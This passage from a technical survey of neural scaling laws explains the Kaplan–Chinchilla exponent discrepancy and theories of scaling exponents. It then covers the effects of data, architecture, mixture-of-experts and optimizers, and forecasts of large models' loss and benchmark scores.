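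On RefinedWeb, counting the last layer's compute lowers the exponent by 0.13, and correcting the warmup and the tuning lowers it by about 0.10 each. These amounts might differ if the corrections were made in another order. The more familiar gap, between 0.73 and 0.50, comes mostly from the last layer and the warmup, because Kaplan's own correction already made up for most of the poor tuning. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old compute count and the long warmup, they got an exponent of 0.717.

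The estimate of 77 billion parameters depends on a long extrapolation, since Chinchilla's budget is about 23,000 times the largest one in the fit. The result could also be circular, because Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on models with 20 tokens per parameter, which may have favored the ratio Chinchilla made famous. They think this effect is small. Small models with more tokens already had an advantage under the original settings because they got enough updates, so tuning specifically for them would probably have gained little.

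They also tested their laws outside the fitted range by training a 901-million-parameter model with 8×10^19 FLOP, about three times the largest budget in that range, using the size and settings the laws prescribed. Its loss of 2.943 was close to the fitted curve. The curve's floor was much less certain, since adding two more measurements to the fit lowered it from 2.01 to 1.68 nats. With only one run, they also could not tell whether another model size would have done better.

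### An explanation from published numbers

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a large part of the answer with algebra. A model's embedding grows in proportion to its width. The rest of the model grows with roughly the cube of its width, if its depth increases in step. If M is the number of parameters outside the embedding, the total is

N = M + ω·M^(1/3)

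where ω is about 47,500, a value that Pearce and Song fitted to the published dimensions of the Chinchilla models. The embedding makes up half of the total when M is about 10 million, but only about 5 percent when M is a billion.

They put this expression into the Chinchilla formula and looked for the M with the lowest loss when compute is counted Kaplan's way, as 6MD. The result is not a power law, because its slope on logarithmic axes changes with scale:

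- for very small models, β/(α/3 + β), which is 0.76 with the refitted constants
- for very large models, β/(α + β), which is 0.51

Between these limits, the slope rises to about 0.98 near 2 million parameters and then falls. A straight line fitted to small models therefore gives an exponent that is too high for large ones. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range, from under a thousand parameters to about 1.5 billion. They got an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones.

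The same approach roughly explains why the two laws disagree about how fast loss falls with compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best achievable loss falls as C^−0.057, while the refitted Chinchilla constants imply that the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.178. When Pearce and Song left out the embedding and the floor, their simulated Chinchilla losses fell as C^−0.069.

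They then trained five models with just 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding. Switching from Kaplan's kind of schedule to Chinchilla's mattered much less. It raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann and colleagues had expected a decrease. A difference of 0.03 means little with five tiny models and no stated uncertainty, but leaving out the embedding changed the exponent by about eight times as much.

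### Where the two explanations agree

Pearce and Song added the embedding back to the count, while Porian and colleagues added back the last layer. In Kaplan's models, these were the same matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Both teams concluded that leaving it out was the largest cause of the disagreement, and that it mattered because the models were small. They also agreed that the learning rate needs tuning for each model size, and that a rate held constant during training is enough to recover an exponent near 0.50.

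They differ on how much of the gap the count explains. In Pearce and Song's simulations, it accounts for all of the difference between 0.50 and 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues attribute a substantial part to the warmup, which Pearce and Song did not test. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point, because they varied the warmup directly and used about a thousand times more compute. However, Pearce and Song simulated much smaller models than Porian and colleagues trained, and the missing matrix matters more at those sizes, so the two estimates could both be right for their own ranges.

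### The claim of a bug

The dispute returned to the news in July 2026. Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI, published a blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, blaming the original law on a bug. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 retold his argument in dramatic terms in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. In this account, Kaplan's team trained every model on the same roughly 130 billion tokens, with a learning rate that decayed to zero by the end. That decay flattened the loss curves, which made it look as if more data would not help. The 2020 paper also stated that the results were largely independent of the learning rate schedule.

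The fixed schedule is well documented. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed it out in 2022, and Porian and colleagues copied it for their reproduction. The rest of Almeida's account rests mostly on his own recollection. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a blog post that checks the Chinese article, reports that Almeida missed the problem himself while at OpenAI and now wants a corrective note on the paper. Neither the post nor the article mentions new training runs, code or internal documents.

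As *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* points out, the retraining results contradict the popular explanation that the two laws disagreed because Kaplan's learning-rate decay was not matched to each compute budget. Kaplan's compute-optimal models stopped training long before the learning rate had fallen noticeably, and matching the decay to each budget closed only a small part of the gap. The schedule did contribute to the error, but mainly through the warmup at the start of training. "Bug" is a poor name for these choices, since Kaplan and colleagues described them in their paper.

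*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related explanation, attributing the error to losses taken from early in training, before the models had converged. This cannot fully explain the error, because compute-optimal models stop training before convergence under either law.

### A good fit to a flawed setup

The quality of the fit did not reveal the problem. When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's setup, a power law explained 99.8 percent of the variation in the best model size on OpenWebText2 and 99.9 percent on RefinedWeb. With the tuned setup, it explained 99.8 and 99.7 percent. The 95 percent interval for the flawed exponent on RefinedWeb was narrow, from 0.82 to 0.85, and far from 0.50.

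Plotting loss against compute would not have exposed the error either. The long warmup and large batches made the small models' losses too high, and omitting the last layer from the compute count made their compute look too low. These errors nearly canceled, so the curve for Kaplan's setup nearly matches the curve for the tuned one.

In 2020, a second study by Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI seemed to confirm the law, finding exponents near 0.73 for images and other kinds of data. Porian and colleagues note that this study counted compute the same way and used the same overly long warmup, so it was not an independent check.

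The published results contained some warning signs. One of Kaplan's charts shows that, at many budgets, the best number of training steps was close to or below the 3,000 warmup steps. Pearce and Song found the counting problem from published numbers alone, but they relied on a comparison with the Chinchilla formula, which came from hundreds of new training runs. Further runs were needed to measure the effect of the warmup and to rule out the decay as the main cause.

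These flaws all matter less as models grow. The last layer uses a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the loss is less sensitive to tuning. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law to smaller models, where the errors were largest, and developers then applied it to models so large that those errors had almost disappeared.

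## Changing the data, the architecture and the optimizer

Developers rarely train a new model with exactly the recipe they used to fit their last scaling law. They filter the text differently, revise the architecture or switch optimizers, and then have to decide how much of the old fit to keep.

Some changes multiply the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor at every scale. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, cutting this part by 10 percent lowers the loss as much as using 1.8 times the training compute, for both small and large models. Other changes alter the exponent, so their benefit grows or shrinks with scale, and the method that works best for small models may not be the best for a large one.

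*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), an early study across several domains, found that better architectures and optimizers lowered the whole error curve but did not change its slope within a given domain. Several theories could explain this. They derive the exponent, which is the slope on a log-log plot, from the data, so new data can change it but most new architectures cannot.

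### Where the exponent could come from

The oldest of these theories is geometric. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) assumes that a network maps its inputs onto a surface with d dimensions, far fewer than the raw data have. The network divides this surface into about N small cells, where N is the parameter count, and approximates the right answer in each cell with a linear function. The cells' side length shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the side length, and the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss above the floor falls as N^(−4/d). Halving the side length takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the loss falls slowly on complicated data, where d is large.

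Sharma and Kaplan tested whether the exponent for model size, α, is about 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data. In small networks trained to imitate another network with a known number of inputs, the measured dimension matched 4/α almost exactly. The fit was much worse for language models, where Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 but the measured dimension was at least 90. The theory allows this gap because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, but such a loose limit predicts little. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies a dimension of about 11, even further from 90. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also traces the exponents to the dimension of the data, in a broader framework with several scaling regimes.

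Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a second theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, which a network learns in order of how often they are useful. They also assume that the kth item is needed with probability proportional to k^−(α+1). Once a network has learned the first n items, its remaining loss depends on the combined frequency of all the others, which falls as n^−α.

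If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. If a network needs to see a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data, and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Both exponents depend on how often each skill is needed to predict the training text, so a different mix of text should change them. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) had already derived the same formula for how loss falls with data from a simpler model, in which many data distributions gave power laws but some did not.

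Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to match these assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, each requiring the network to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. On real text, however, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes in the Pythia family of language models instead of dropping once, so Michaud and colleagues have to assume that most tokens draw on many skills.

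That assumption makes the theory hard to refute using evidence from individual tokens, but the link between the two exponents is easier to check. With α = 0.348, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the refit of the Chinchilla data gave 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02.

The most precise prediction so far comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. It uses two measurable properties of text:

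- The next token becomes easier to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding text. The remaining uncertainty falls toward its floor as n^−γ, where n is the number of preceding tokens.
- Tokens that are further apart are less strongly correlated. The correlation falls as n^−κ, where n is the distance between them.

In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance n at which their strength, n^−κ, falls to P^(−1/2), which is P^(1/(2κ)) tokens. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the loss above the floor falls as P^(−γ/(2κ)).

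For TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic stories, γ is 0.325 and κ is 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama-style models and found exponents that agreed with both predictions over most of the range they tested.

No constant in the formula was fitted to the learning curve, so this is stronger evidence than a good fit would be. But the team needed trained language models as well as the text to estimate γ, though several architectures gave consistent values. The tests covered correlations over only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can process more than 100,000 tokens at once. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep architectures might share these exponents and differ only in their constants, but they have not tested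 this widely.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives scaling laws from statistical patterns in text but does not explain why text has those patterns.

Another explanation is that the cause lies in the network. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that a language model has to represent many more features than its width allows, so the features interfere with one another. This interference adds a term to the loss that is inversely proportional to the width. If the parameter count N grows as the cube of the width, this term falls as N^(−1/3), close to the refitted Chinchilla exponent. On this account, better text would not necessarily change the exponent for model size.

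### Random graphs and simplified language

If power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, they should disappear when the data have none. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) tested this with a random graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. They generated sequences by stepping repeatedly from one point to a random neighbor. All the points come up about equally often, and correlations between steps fade exponentially, so neither follows a power law. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point.

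The loss still followed power laws. On average, the squared error of the power-law fits was about 7 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve for model size, and 24 times smaller for data. The skill-based theory and the theory based on text correlations both require a power law in the data, so neither applies here. The geometric theory does not obviously apply either, because a sequence of labels has no smooth surface to divide.

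Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. They first used sequences that matched web text only in how often one token follows another, then text generated by very small transformers, and finally the web text itself. The models in this table all had two layers and the same training setup.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
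| Steps on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token pairs from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The data clearly affect the exponent. For model size, nearly all of the change occurs between token pairs and the simplest generated text. The last three exponents are well within each other's spread.

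The training recipe may also change the exponent, even when the data stays the same. The models in the table used maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for adjusting initial values and learning rates to a network's width. With standard rules, longer inputs and larger batches, the exponent for model size on web text was 0.35 instead of 0.50. Barkeshli and colleagues call this result preliminary because three settings changed at once and the models were small.

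### Leaving out the floor

Testing these theories requires a correct exponent for comparison, but a common shortcut gives the wrong one. Many researchers plot loss against model size on logarithmic axes and take the slope of a straight line, which assumes that loss has no floor above zero.

With unlimited data, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.61 nats for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.17 nats for one with a billion. On log-log axes, a straight line through these two points has a slope of 0.08, less than a quarter of the formula's exponent of 0.348. Most of the loss is a floor that scale cannot remove, so the total falls by a much smaller percentage than the part above the floor.

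Barkeshli and colleagues found the same problem in the Pythia data used by Michaud and colleagues. Leaving out the floor cut the exponent almost in half and made the squared error nearly ten times larger. They write that, in practice, this omission can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Michaud and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia and noted that it was close to Kaplan's 0.076. Neither fit included a floor, so their agreement does not show that a theory should predict either number.

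Even with a floor added, the exponent depends on which runs a researcher includes. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the original Chinchilla data separately at each model size, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Their fits were also sensitive to the range of scales chosen, which ordinary confidence intervals do not reflect.

### Better text

When the Chinese company DeepSeek planned its first language model, released in 2024, it repeated its fixed-budget experiments on three datasets to measure how the data affect the compute-optimal split between model size and amount of training data. The exponent a, which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute, was 0.45 on an early version of DeepSeek's own data, 0.52 on a later, cleaner version, and 0.58 on OpenWebText2, which DeepSeek considered cleaner still. DeepSeek concluded that developers with better text should spend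 more of any extra compute on model size. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) credits the DeepSeek study with showing that high-quality data make training more efficient.

Over four orders of magnitude of compute, the gap between exponents of 0.45 and 0.58 changes the best model size by a factor of 3.3. How much the data affects the exponent is uncertain, though. Porian and colleagues, who tuned their settings for each model size, found that the exponent differed by only 0.02 between OpenWebText2 and another web dataset.

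Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the benefits of better text with those of better models. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include changes to the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest collections draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use trained classifiers to pick out useful pages.

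At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as 12.0 times more compute, and six years of improvements in recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times more. The gains were mostly independent, since a model that simply added a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

Patel and Han could not compare losses, because the models were trained on different text and any one test text would suit some of them better than others. They instead compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. This measure may favor the newer collections if their filters select text that resembles such questions.

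The result is also specific to small models. The comparison was made at 10^19 FLOP, and the largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 million times as much compute. Patel and Han think that data quality might matter less at that scale, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text, unlike a small one. They add that much work on architectures was meant to make large training runs possible, and a comparison between small models does not measure that benefit. The 12-fold gain measures a shift at one point on the curve, so it does not show whether the slope changed.

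### Repeated text

Developers who run out of good text can train on the same text for several epochs, or passes over the data. The Chinchilla formula assumes a single epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) revised it for repeated data by replacing the token count with an effective count, in which each further epoch adds less than the last. Repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to about four epochs.

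Under this law, extra epochs can never do harm. In reality, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it, and its loss on new text rises. A 2026 revision by Lovelace and colleagues adds a penalty for this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P·(R−1)^r·N^p/U^q

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs, so UR is the total number of training tokens, counting repeats. P, r, p and q are fitted constants. With one epoch, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty grows with more epochs and larger models and shrinks with more unique tokens.

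*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a dataset of 100 million tokens, this law makes the strange prediction that the best achievable loss falls until compute reaches about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and then rises. Earlier studies missed this because they stopped at smaller compute budgets.

As with Kaplan's exponent, the cause was settings that did not suit every scale. Lovelace's team had used the same settings for every run, including the same weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero and limits memorization. Baron and colleagues searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of model size, data and epochs. The best weight decay grew as N^0.40 and R^0.66, so a fixed value was far too low for large models trained for many epochs.

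They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. A larger model memorizes faster, but adding another model to the average usually reduces overfitting. With Lovelace's recipe, the loss reached its minimum of 3.35 nats at 10^19 FLOP. With the new settings and ensembling, the loss was 3.27 nats at the same budget and below 3.20 at ten times that. Baron and colleagues chose the configurations from smaller runs, then tested them with up to 12 times more compute.

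These experiments used at most 400 million unique tokens and models below 400 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about how often a frontier developer should repeat trillions of tokens. The form of the law is also unsettled. Bryant and Liu report that their own formula extrapolated best in 16 of 18 tests, but they did not compare it with Lovelace's. Baron and colleagues tried both and found that Lovelace's generally fitted better. Bryant and Liu also warn that the constants in their formula apply only to one type of architecture, one source of data and one training recipe.

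### Architectures whose ranking changes

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models to find out whether different architectures scale alike. They compared ten designs, with models ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and trained all the models for the same number of steps on the same web text.

The best design changed with scale. At about 250 million parameters, a transformer with gated layers had a loss of 1.71, compared with 1.75 for the ordinary transformer. At about 2.9 billion parameters, both had a loss of 1.49. Across all sizes, the ordinary transformer improved most steeply with scale, even though other designs often beat it at a given budget.

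Some designs scaled much worse. Going from the base to the large size cut the ordinary transformer's loss by about 8 percent, but cut the loss of Performer, which approximates attention to reduce computation, by only about 3 percent. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, got worse as it grew.

This contradicts the idea that architecture only shifts the curve, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of models. Each slope came from a straight line fitted to a handful of model sizes, with no allowance for a floor. A design already close to the floor then appears to scale badly because it has less left to gain. Tay and colleagues also used the same training length and much the same settings for every size, which Porian and colleagues later showed can distort a slope. Tay and colleagues advise readers not to trust their largest Switch Transformer, whose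 shape they had scaled poorly.

These problems could explain the small differences between designs similar to the ordinary transformer. They are less likely to explain why a model barely improves or gets worse. The results fit a weaker version of the theory, in which many similar designs share an exponent but some designs do not.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many parallel versions, called experts. A small router sends each token to one or a few of them. Only the parameters that process a given token are active for it, so the total number of parameters can grow while the number of active ones stays about the same. Compute per token depends on the active parameters, so a law with a single parameter count N cannot describe these models.

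Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted one of the first laws for them, using 168 models and three routing methods. Leaving aside a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, it is

log L = a·log N + b·log X + c·log N·log X + d

where N is the number of active parameters, X is the number of experts, and a, b, c and d are constants. The constant b is negative because more experts lower the loss. But c is positive, so the benefit shrinks as the model grows and vanishes when log N reaches −b/c. For the best routing method, this happened at 937 billion parameters. For the other two, it happened at 85 and 83 billion.

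The first of these numbers is very sensitive to small changes in the constants. The published constants for the best method are b = −0.108 and c = 0.009, which put the limit near a trillion parameters. If c were 0.010, the limit would be 63 billion.

The larger problem was the training length. Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. A model with 85 billion active parameters would get only 1.5 tokens per parameter. Such a model is limited more by data than by capacity, and extra experts mostly add capacity. The team knew that the limits depended on the number of tokens and expected them to rise with longer training.

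Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained over 100 models on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts. With a granularity of G, each expert is split into G smaller ones and each token goes to G times as many, so the number of active parameters does not change. They fitted

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

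and compared compute-optimal models of both kinds. The advantage now grew with scale. At 10^20 FLOP, a mixture-of-experts model matched an ordinary model trained with 20 times the compute, and above 10^25 FLOP the predicted factor was more than 40.

The change of direction is more convincing than the number 40. The largest model's training run would have used less than 3×10^21 FLOP even if all 3.7 billion parameters had been active for 130 billion tokens, so the forecast extrapolates the law at least 3,000-fold in compute. The fitted floor, c, is only 0.47 nats, against 1.82 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. The two studies used different text, but the low floor may be another case of runs that cover too short a range to determine it.

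Later work supports the direction. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws, of which only Clark's has no term for the amount of data. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites tests with more than 50 billion parameters in which mixture-of-experts models matched or beat ordinary ones with the same or less active compute. Its own theory describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the law's constants and leaves its exponents unchanged.

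*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) examines sparsity, roughly the share of a model that is idle for any one token. At all five compute budgets, greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss, up to the highest sparsity covered, 98.1 percent. It also raised the best total size and lowered the best active size, so no single ratio of tokens to parameters can apply to both ordinary and sparse models. These budgets count only arithmetic, and as the title indicates, the best model by that measure may not be the best one to run on a real cluster.

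### Optimizers

Researchers often claim large speedups for new optimizers based on tests with small models. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared ten optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), tuning each one separately. The usual baseline is AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter individually. The fastest alternatives, such as Muon, treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix. They were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Earlier studies had claimed up to twofold speedups, partly because they had not tuned AdamW as carefully.

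A simple shift would have given the same speedup at every size. The decline could mean that the advantage disappears in large models, but four model sizes between 100 million and 1.2 billion parameters are a short range for that forecast. Clark also found an advantage that vanished with size, but that result depended on a condition that later researchers changed, so extending this trend is risky.

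Barkeshli and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a scaling law can be separated from its optimizer. Small models often have enough parameters to perform better, but training fails to find the right values. If a better optimizer helped small models more than large ones, the curve would flatten. They suggest that the power law in model size might disappear with the best possible optimizer and settings at every size. Nobody can run that experiment, but the argument implies that a measured exponent partly reflects how well current methods train models of different sizes.

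### Why developers train past the optimal ratio

According to Patel and Han, frontier models train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens for their size, or 2,000 tokens per parameter if the optimum is 20. This doesn't contradict the Chinchilla law, because the law minimizes loss for a fixed amount of training compute, while developers also pay to run the model afterward.

If users send and receive T tokens over the model's lifetime, at about 2N operations each, the total compute is

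6ND + 2NT

A smaller N lowers both terms, and a developer can make up for the lost capacity by training on more tokens. Sardana and colleagues included inference compute in a scaling law in 2024.

Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would need about 3.7 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to reach the same loss. Training it would take 30 percent more compute, but processing each token after training would take half as much. The smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.6 trillion tokens after training. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 30 trillion training tokens and more than five times Chinchilla's training compute to reach that loss.

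Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models generate many answers and learn from the results, makes small models even more attractive because they take less compute to generate those answers. Patel and Han name this as one reason for the high ratios. Expensive data, however, favors training on less unique text for more epochs. Bryant and Liu's formula can include a price for each unique token, and the best plan shifts in this direction as that price rises.

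None of this refutes the claim about the best split of a training budget. Developers even use the same formula to calculate how much extra training a smaller model needs, but they then apply it far from the ratios where it was fitted, and the refits to public training runs showed that it is less accurate there. Forecasting benchmark scores for such models adds further sources of error.

### What carried over

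| | New data | New architecture | New optimizer or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law shape | Held, even on random graphs, but repeated text needs an extra term | Held for mixture-of-experts models, but ALBERT got worse with size | Held, even with poorly chosen settings |
| Exponent | Changed with the complexity of the data | Similar for close relatives of the transformer, different for some other designs | Changed with the settings |
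| Best ratio of tokens to parameters | Changed, by an uncertain amount | Changed with sparsity | Changed with tuning |
| Ranking of methods | Data and recipe gains mostly added up, tested only on small models | Changed with model size | The lead of newer optimizers shrank with model size |

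## Predicting a large model's loss and benchmark scores in advance

A developer who has settled on a recipe still has to decide whether a large training run is worth the money. OpenAI made forecasts for GPT-4 before its training finished. Other teams have mostly published their forecasts with the results, when they could see which version of their method had worked.

### Forecasting the loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an unusually long extrapolation. The team fitted

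L(C) = aC^b + c

to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. Even the largest of these models used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. According to OpenAI, the forecast was highly accurate, but it published a chart and no error figure. It also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

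Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, ran a shorter but more open test. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The number of tokens per parameter, M, ranged from 5 to 640. If the exponents α and β in the Chinchilla formula are equal, replacing N and D with C and M gives

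L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η)·C^−η, where η = α/2

On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor then falls along a line, and M changes the line's height but not its slope.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to five small models that used 2.4×10^19 FLOP in total. It predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took about 300 times as much compute as the five combined, to within 0.7 percent. The error was also 0.7 percent for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. This error is small but not trivial, because with the refitted Chinchilla constants, changing Chinchilla's loss by 0.7 percent takes roughly a 1.7-fold change in training compute.

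Gadre and colleagues do not say that they fixed any forecast before the large runs. They had also searched 435 small models for good configurations and dropped a group that did better than the trend.

That search may have mattered as much as the formula. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law appeared. With 64 combinations it was recognizable, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need a long search because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Even with good tuning, small errors compound in an extrapolation, so Lourie and colleagues trust qualitative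 conclusions, such as which of two designs scales better, more than exact loss predictions.

### From loss to a benchmark score

OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming problems. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. Across a set of problems, the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

−mean(log pass rate) = α·C^−k

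OpenAI recorded these forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. It based them only on information available before training began and on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the small models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one with a published chart, and almost as good for four others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

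This method cannot handle a problem that the small models never solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It also predicts the average log pass rate, not the average pass rate that is usually reported. A model that solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time has the same average log pass rate as a model that solves both 30 percent of the time, although their average pass rates are 50 and 30 percent. Even a perfect forecast of the average log pass rate would therefore not have given GPT-4's overall HumanEval score of 67.0 percent.

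Meta predicted benchmark accuracy in two steps, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). First, it fitted a linear relationship between training compute and the log-likelihood that a model assigns to a benchmark's correct answers, using compute-optimal models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP. Second, it converted log-likelihood into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near chance and near the top. It fitted the sigmoid to the same models plus its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute but also different data and a different tokenizer.

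The largest Llama 3 model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest runs in the first step. Meta says the forecast only slightly underestimated the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, but gives no error figure. Meta could have used the method to make a forecast before training the model, but does not say that it recorded one beforehand.

ARC Challenge is the only benchmark that Meta shows, and it was an easy test of its predictions. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3 percent on it in 2023. A sigmoid is almost flat near its ceiling, so even a large error in the predicted likelihood barely changes the predicted score.

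In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict the performance of two larger open models, OLMo 2 7B and 13B. The ladder models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and were trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The 7B and 13B models were trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens, respectively. The whole ladder took 5.2×10^21 FLOP, about 1 percent of the compute used to train the two larger models combined.

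Bhagia and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to the loss on each benchmark's correct answers for the first step and used a sigmoid, as Meta had, for the second. They also tried a version that starts from the loss on ordinary web text. The table gives the errors in percentage points of accuracy, with the 7-billion-parameter model first.

| Benchmark | Using loss on correct answers | Using loss on web text |
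|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 2.6 |
| PIQA | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 / 1.7 | 3.7 / 4.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 / 3.5 | 4.2 / 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 / 3.7 | 1.0 / 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 / 10.0 | 1.0 / 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 / 11.1 | 0.9 / 2.5 |

The forecast based on the loss on correct answers was worst on ARC-Challenge, the benchmark Meta had used to show that its method worked. Using the loss on web text gave a lower average error for both models. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the loss on correct answers because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have more than four times as many questions as any of the other benchmarks, so their scores are less noisy. This reason is sensible, but they could already see the large models' scores when they gave it, and they describe no forecast fixed in advance.

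They also suggest treating large fluctuations in the largest ladder model's benchmark loss over its last ten saved checkpoints as a warning sign that the benchmark will be hard to forecast. Across ten benchmarks, the size of these fluctuations had a correlation of 0.82 with the second step's error for the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of that correlation comes from one benchmark, Winogrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without Winogrande, the published numbers give a correlation of only 0.33.

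The same ladder was also used to predict the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model trained with about 220 times the ladder's compute. Errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

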